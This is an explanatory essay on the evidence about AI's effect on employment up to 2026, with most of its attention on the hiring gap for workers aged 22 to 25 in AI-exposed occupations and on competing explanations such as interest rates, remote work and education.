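One benchmark for AI's effect on employment is the time workers say it saves them. By this measure, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours on the dates studied. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would have fallen by about 0.36 percent for every 1 percent of working time spent using AI.

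A repeat of the Budget Lab's comparison, covering early 2022 to early 2026, found that employment grew about 1 percent more in occupations more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. The margin of error runs from about 5 percent less growth to about 8 percent more. The low end corresponds to a job loss of 0.39 percent for every 1 percent of time spent using AI.

The data do not exclude the possibility that employers turned every hour saved by AI into job losses. If they had, employment in the more exposed occupations would have fallen about 4.6 percent behind employment in the others by early 2026, and the data can rule out only a shortfall of more than 5 percent.

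The result is close enough that technical choices can change it. One variant, which removes a trend from 2015–19, has an upper limit of 0.38. This variant seemed to exclude full conversion when Meng and Chen first estimated it with 499 random resamplings of the data, but not when they used almost 2 million. A second comparison, which ends in early 2025, is less close, with an upper limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

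Studies can also find job losses that AI did not cause. Across 686 occupations, employment from May 2022 to May 2025 grew about 2.7 percent less for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of additional observed exposure to AI. But the more exposed occupations were already growing more slowly from 2016 to 2019, by about 1.6 percent per standard deviation. When Meng and Chen compared only occupations in the same broad group, such as one kind of office clerk with another, the 2.7 percent gap shrank to 0.7 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

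American workers report that AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their work hours, which equals the work of 2.3 to 3.6 million people. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is 48,000 to 75,000 jobs a month, too few to stand out in any one month's payroll survey.

Unlike the comparison of occupations, the national unemployment rate limits how many people displaced by AI could still be looking for work. If AI had displaced 2.3 to 3.6 million people and all of them were still looking, they would make up between a third and a half of today's unemployed. Without them, the unemployment rate would be between 1.9 and 2.7 percent, and it has not been that low in the United States since the early 1950s. If AI did displace that many people, most must have found other jobs or left the labour force.

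Danish records give a tighter limit. Meng and Chen calculate that at most about 35 percent of the time AI saved there could have become job losses, or about 43 percent under a less favourable assumption. The calculation assumes that only young workers lost jobs and that people who took up AI because their employer encouraged it saved as much time as other users. Because it compares workplaces that encourage AI with those that don't, it would also miss any losses that affected both.

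For their American calculation, Meng and Chen assume that people in occupations with twice the exposure spend twice as much time using AI. If AI use is spread more evenly across occupations, the comparison can rule out even less. They also chose several settings after seeing the results, and the time surveys leave out agents that work unattended.

The same test should become more informative as AI use grows. If workers spent twice as much time with AI and still saved 0.36 hours per hour of use, full conversion of the saved time into job losses would leave employment in the more exposed occupations about 9 percent behind, well outside the present margin of error. If those occupations still kept pace, the data would rule out full conversion. In 2026, the null results are fair evidence against job losses much larger than the time AI saves, but poor evidence against smaller ones.

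### Layoffs that wait for a recession

Stable employment data would also be less reassuring if firms tend to delay automation layoffs until the economy weakens. Briggs made this argument in a Goldman Sachs note in October 2026, and two of the bank's other economists, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, had made it a year earlier. Lichtenberg reports the evidence.

Briggs looked first at routine jobs, such as those of clerks, secretaries, machine operators and mechanics. Their share of American employment held steady while the economy grew, but it fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. The usual explanation is that managers can keep outdated jobs while sales are rising, but reorganise when they have to cut costs, and then have no reason to refill the posts when business recovers.

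He found the same pattern in two narrower comparisons. Across industries, productivity gains from technology raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more when the national rate was already rising. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, each percentage point added to national unemployment was associated with an extra 4 percent fall in employment over five years. At that rate, a recession that raised unemployment from 4 to 7 percent would cut employment in such occupations by an extra 12 percent. Among the 8 or 9 million routine office jobs that Acemoglu considers most vulnerable to AI, that would mean losing about a million more jobs.

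This evidence is limited because it covers only four downturns. Recessions also hit factories especially hard, so some routine jobs may have disappeared because plants closed or production moved abroad. Employers may need less pressure to adopt AI than earlier technology because it is cheap to try, and they already blamed it for many job cuts in 2026, when there was no recession.

If Goldman's argument is right, data from 2026 cannot distinguish well between AI displacing few people and AI having already made many jobs easy to cut, with employers not yet having a reason to cut them. Both fit an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent and a labour market with little hiring and few layoffs. The difference would appear in the next recession. Employment in office jobs exposed to AI would fall and recover with the rest of the economy in the first case, and fall further and stay down in the second.

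Forecasters do not expect a recession soon. The 2027 unemployment forecasts that Carbonaro collected are about 4.1 percent (J.P. Morgan), 4.3 percent (the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey of professional forecasters) and 4.5 percent (the Congressional Budget Office). Goldman's argument implies that much of the displacement it forecasts would come after 2030 if the American economy avoids a recession until then.

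## Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

Workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations whose tasks AI does well are a small group, but they are the clearest exception to national figures that show little disruption. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment among these workers was falling behind that of others their age, and the gap has since grown. Other researchers have found a similar gap in government records but disagree about its size and how much of it AI caused.

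### What the payroll records show

The data come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the firms that appear in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. Following a fixed set of firms keeps new ADP customers from being counted as new jobs. The researchers ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores, divided them into five groups, and counted the workers of each age in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

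A firm that loses a large customer may stop hiring, and if it employs many young programmers, the hiring freeze would look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compared jobs with different levels of AI exposure inside the same firm in the same month. If the number of young workers at a firm falls by 5 percent in the least exposed jobs and by 20 percent in the most exposed, the estimate includes only the difference of about 15 points.

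| Version | Data up to | Gap after removing firm-level shocks | Simple gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | – |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | No longer the headline figure | 19% |

The headline figure rose from 13 to 19 percent, but the 19 percent figure uses a simpler measure, on which the gap grew from 15 to 19 percent in eleven months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer this measure because it involves no modelling choices. They also admit that their firm-level estimates became more sensitive to such choices after they improved their data, which weakens the study's best protection against misleading shocks.

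The August 2026 version sets out six facts:

1. AI has not caused widespread displacement. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. Their number fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Since 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81, the exposed groups are 19 percent short of where equal growth would have put them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
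3. The gap has widened steadily since the first version of the study.
4. It comes mainly from less hiring. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.
5. Young employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it as an aid, employment held steady or rose.
6. Base pay has hardly changed with exposure, though the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares.

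### How a 19 percent gap can open without layoffs

Suppose that 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. Over three and a half years, 100 people leave each group because they quit, are promoted or turn 26, and no firm dismisses anyone. Employers hire 89 young people into the exposed jobs and 110 into the others, so the exposed group ends up 19 percent smaller than the other. The gap would also be 19 percent if the exposed group stayed at 100 and the other grew to 123.

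A gap of this kind can also overstate how many people are out of work. If an exposed and a less exposed group would each have had 100 workers, but ten graduates become home health aides instead of junior programmers, the exposed group has 90 workers and the other has 110. The exposed group is then 18 percent smaller, although all 200 people have jobs. Something like this may have happened at ADP's customers, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent. They still did much worse than workers aged 35 to 40, whose employment grew by 11 percent.

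Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in a similar ADP sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. About 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations, so the dispute concerns roughly 4 percent of workers. The missing growth equals about 0.9 percent of all jobs in the sample, or about 1.4 million jobs if the sample matched the whole country. The national number is probably lower, partly because ADP's customers employ more people in exposed occupations than the average firm does.

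### What government records show

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that link workers to employers. It finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed ones. An immediate drop in hiring explains most of the fall.

From 2022 to 2024, young employment grew about 2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, according to the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey. The gap in ADP's payroll records was 13 points. But the two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They disagree mainly about education, health care and public administration, where young employment in exposed occupations did well in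 the survey. The payroll figure is therefore more believable for office industries than for the whole economy.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used the monthly household survey up to September 2026 to compare the youngest workers with those aged 30 to 49. They found almost no gap before mid-2025 and a gap of about 12 percent afterward. The number of young people in exposed occupations did not fall, while their employment elsewhere grew by about 8 percent. The 12 percent estimate is fragile, because it shrank to 2 percent, which could be due to chance, when Meng and Chen gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

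### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that higher interest rates explain the decline better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in this conclusion, but their evidence about timing is strong. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022. Almost half of the fall in young employment among software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT with privacy assurances for companies. Few firms could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot in six months.

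They also point out that a general hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group first. Suppose a profession has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. Everyone gets a year older, so no 22-year-olds remain and the 22–25 group loses a quarter of its members. Each older group keeps its size because younger colleagues move up into it. The drop among beginners would appear in employment data even though no employer had treated young workers differently.

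Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others, such as construction. Allowing for this sensitivity only changes their estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The test is weaker than it looks, because the sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and mostly reflect how rates affect industries that make goods. As for ageing, they find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations where few workers have degrees. In both groups, workers in exposed and other jobs start at more similar ages, so a general hiring freeze should not separate them as much.

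The employment gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which is the stronger argument against rates as the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that something other than AI probably caused part of the early fall. When they control for firm-level shocks, the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024, by which time firms had AI tools they could use at work.

Tucker's estimate lies between the two positions. Monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young employment, or about 3 of the 12 points, but it does not explain why hiring fell so abruptly in the most exposed industries. The abrupt fall is also hard to attribute to AI, because hardly any employers were using ChatGPT in its first months. At least some of the early drop must have come from the slump that had already begun.

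### The hiring boom, education and remote work

The end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom cannot be the whole explanation, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues get almost the same result when they exclude computer occupations, and a slightly smaller one when they exclude technology firms.

The boom also reached other exposed occupations. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, returning the two groups to their earlier relative position by November 2022. The remaining 17 points are harder to explain as a return to normal.

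Controlling for education weakens the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap for the most exposed fifth falls from 18 points to 9. In their sample of firms that starts in 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be chance. Something else, such as lost learning during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, who are more likely to work in exposed occupations. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that degrees certify, in which case controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to tell apart with this data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates.

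Remote work may also discourage employers from hiring beginners, because it is harder to train someone from a distance. The Daily Upside reports an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among graduates under 29. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, so remote work would account for about 0.4 points. Remote work explains the payroll gap less well. A gap of 15 points remains after allowing for it, and exposed occupations also did worse among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

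### The same pattern in 2001 and 2008

Meng and Chen applied today's exposure scores to the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09, when AI could not have been the cause. The table covers 21 states with records for all three periods.

| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
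| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Relative decline of the young in exposed industries | 15% | 18% | 16% |

In the recent period, young employment in exposed industries ended about 20 percent behind other industries (0.87 / 1.09 = 0.80), while older employment ended about 5 percent behind. Young employment in exposed industries therefore fell 16 percent relative to older employment (0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84). The relative decline was almost the same in the earlier downturns, so employers in these industries evidently cut back on beginners first, whatever their reason for saving money.

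The recent case is still unusual, because there was no recession between 2022 and 2025. Meng and Chen found no gap as large in periods without a recession from 2004 to 2019. Exposed industries also kept their older staff this time, after cutting them in both earlier downturns. However, the recent comparison starts from late 2021 and 2022, the height of the hiring boom, which makes any later fall look larger. When Meng and Chen shuffled exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, about one shuffle in eight gave an equally large gap. The decline may therefore have more to do with being in finance or technology than with exposure to AI.

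### Whether the gap follows AI use

If AI caused the gap, it should be wider where people use AI more, and within the United States it is. Employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least in the states where they use it least. Junior hiring also slowed at firms that advertised for people to install AI. But both results could partly reflect the technology industry, whose firms adopt AI early and cluster in a few states.

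A cleaner comparison comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether employers encouraged the use of AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. This is the best single piece of evidence against AI as the cause, though a firm that doesn't encourage AI use now could still stop hiring beginners because it expects AI to do their work later.

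The best evidence for the AI explanation is that young employment grew more slowly in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks, while using AI as an aid shows no such link. For each standard deviation increase in automation in how people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, young employment grew about 10 percent less. The difference was about 4 percent for ages 26 to 30 and 1 percent or less after 40. Higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the household survey, but it was too imprecise to be strong evidence.

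Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results in *No Widespread Displacement* "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". A reasonable reading is that the hiring slump started the gap and AI has probably helped widen it since 2024, though nobody has measured well by how much.

### Recent graduates

Unemployment among recent graduates has risen and fallen, unlike the gap in the payroll records, which has widened steadily. The New York Fed put the rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 at 5.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and about 5.7 percent in the fourth. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that the rate had fallen to 5.2 percent by the Fed's November 2026 update. That is still well above the 4.0 percent rate for all workers, and 42.5 percent of recent graduates held jobs that typically do not require a degree.

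Trouble in the labour market often shows up first in summer, when new graduates start looking for work. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates from June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped searching added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase.

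These findings fit the payroll data if graduates who cannot become junior analysts take other work. Young people without degrees have also had a harder time. *Class of 2026*, a series by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, finds low hiring in every industry and attributes young people's difficulties to a labour market in which employers hire little and workers stay in their jobs. Low hiring everywhere would raise unemployment among all young people, but would not by itself explain why exposed occupations did worse than others.

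### Why AI might affect beginners first

A new accountant knows the rules and how to apply them. An experienced one also knows which clients tend to hide bad news and when an odd figure matters. Economists call the first kind of knowledge codified, because people can write it down and teach it, and the second tacit, because people learn it by doing the work. Language models learn from text, so they have a lot of codified knowledge. Senior colleagues also already check much of what junior staff produce, such as first drafts and routine analysis, and they can check an AI's drafts in the same way.

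Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a rough test of this by scoring how much occupations rely on codified and tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations where codified knowledge matters more, and employment of experienced workers grew faster where tacit knowledge matters more. The first result disappears when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, but the second remains.

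AI could also make beginners more attractive to employers by letting them do work that used to need experience. Meng and Chen cite a study that linked adopting Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. But firms have a reason to cut junior hiring regardless of which tasks AI does best, because leaving a post empty is cheaper and less painful than dismissing an employee.

### What thinner junior hiring could mean by 2030

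Employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI is falling much more slowly than Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs requires. It has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year since ChatGPT's release, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. At that pace it would be about a quarter lower in May 2030 than in November 2022. To halve between May 2025 and May 2030, it would have to fall by about 15 percent a year from now on, roughly four times as fast. Age is only a rough stand-in for entry-level jobs.

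Job advertisements suggest that beginners continued to have trouble finding work in 2026. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that American entry-level advertisements fell by 7.5 percent in the year to May, while senior ones rose by 14.7 percent. Workers with at least ten years' experience sent 30 percent of the applications for entry-level jobs, so new graduates also face more competition for the remaining openings.

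The people whom firms did not hire between 2023 and 2026 will be roughly 26 to 32 years old in 2030. Most 28-year-old accountants entered the occupation when they were younger, so the gap should move up the age range even if AI has no further effect. This may have already started, since in the household survey, workers aged 26 to 29 in exposed occupations are about 8 percent behind, while those aged 30 to 34 show no gap. In 2030, an economist could easily mistake a shortfall among 30-year-olds for a sign that AI is taking over the work of experienced employees.

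Entry-level jobs also train future senior staff. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) describes how AI is reducing entry-level jobs in software engineering, where juniors used to learn by doing the simpler work. A firm that stops training beginners saves money immediately and may be able to hire experienced people from competitors, but only while some competitors still train them. If AI cannot do senior work by 2030, firms could face a shortage of experienced workers in their late twenties and early thirties and have to pay them more. If AI can do senior work by then, there may be no shortage, and young people who missed a first job will have lost both the training and the career that would have followed.
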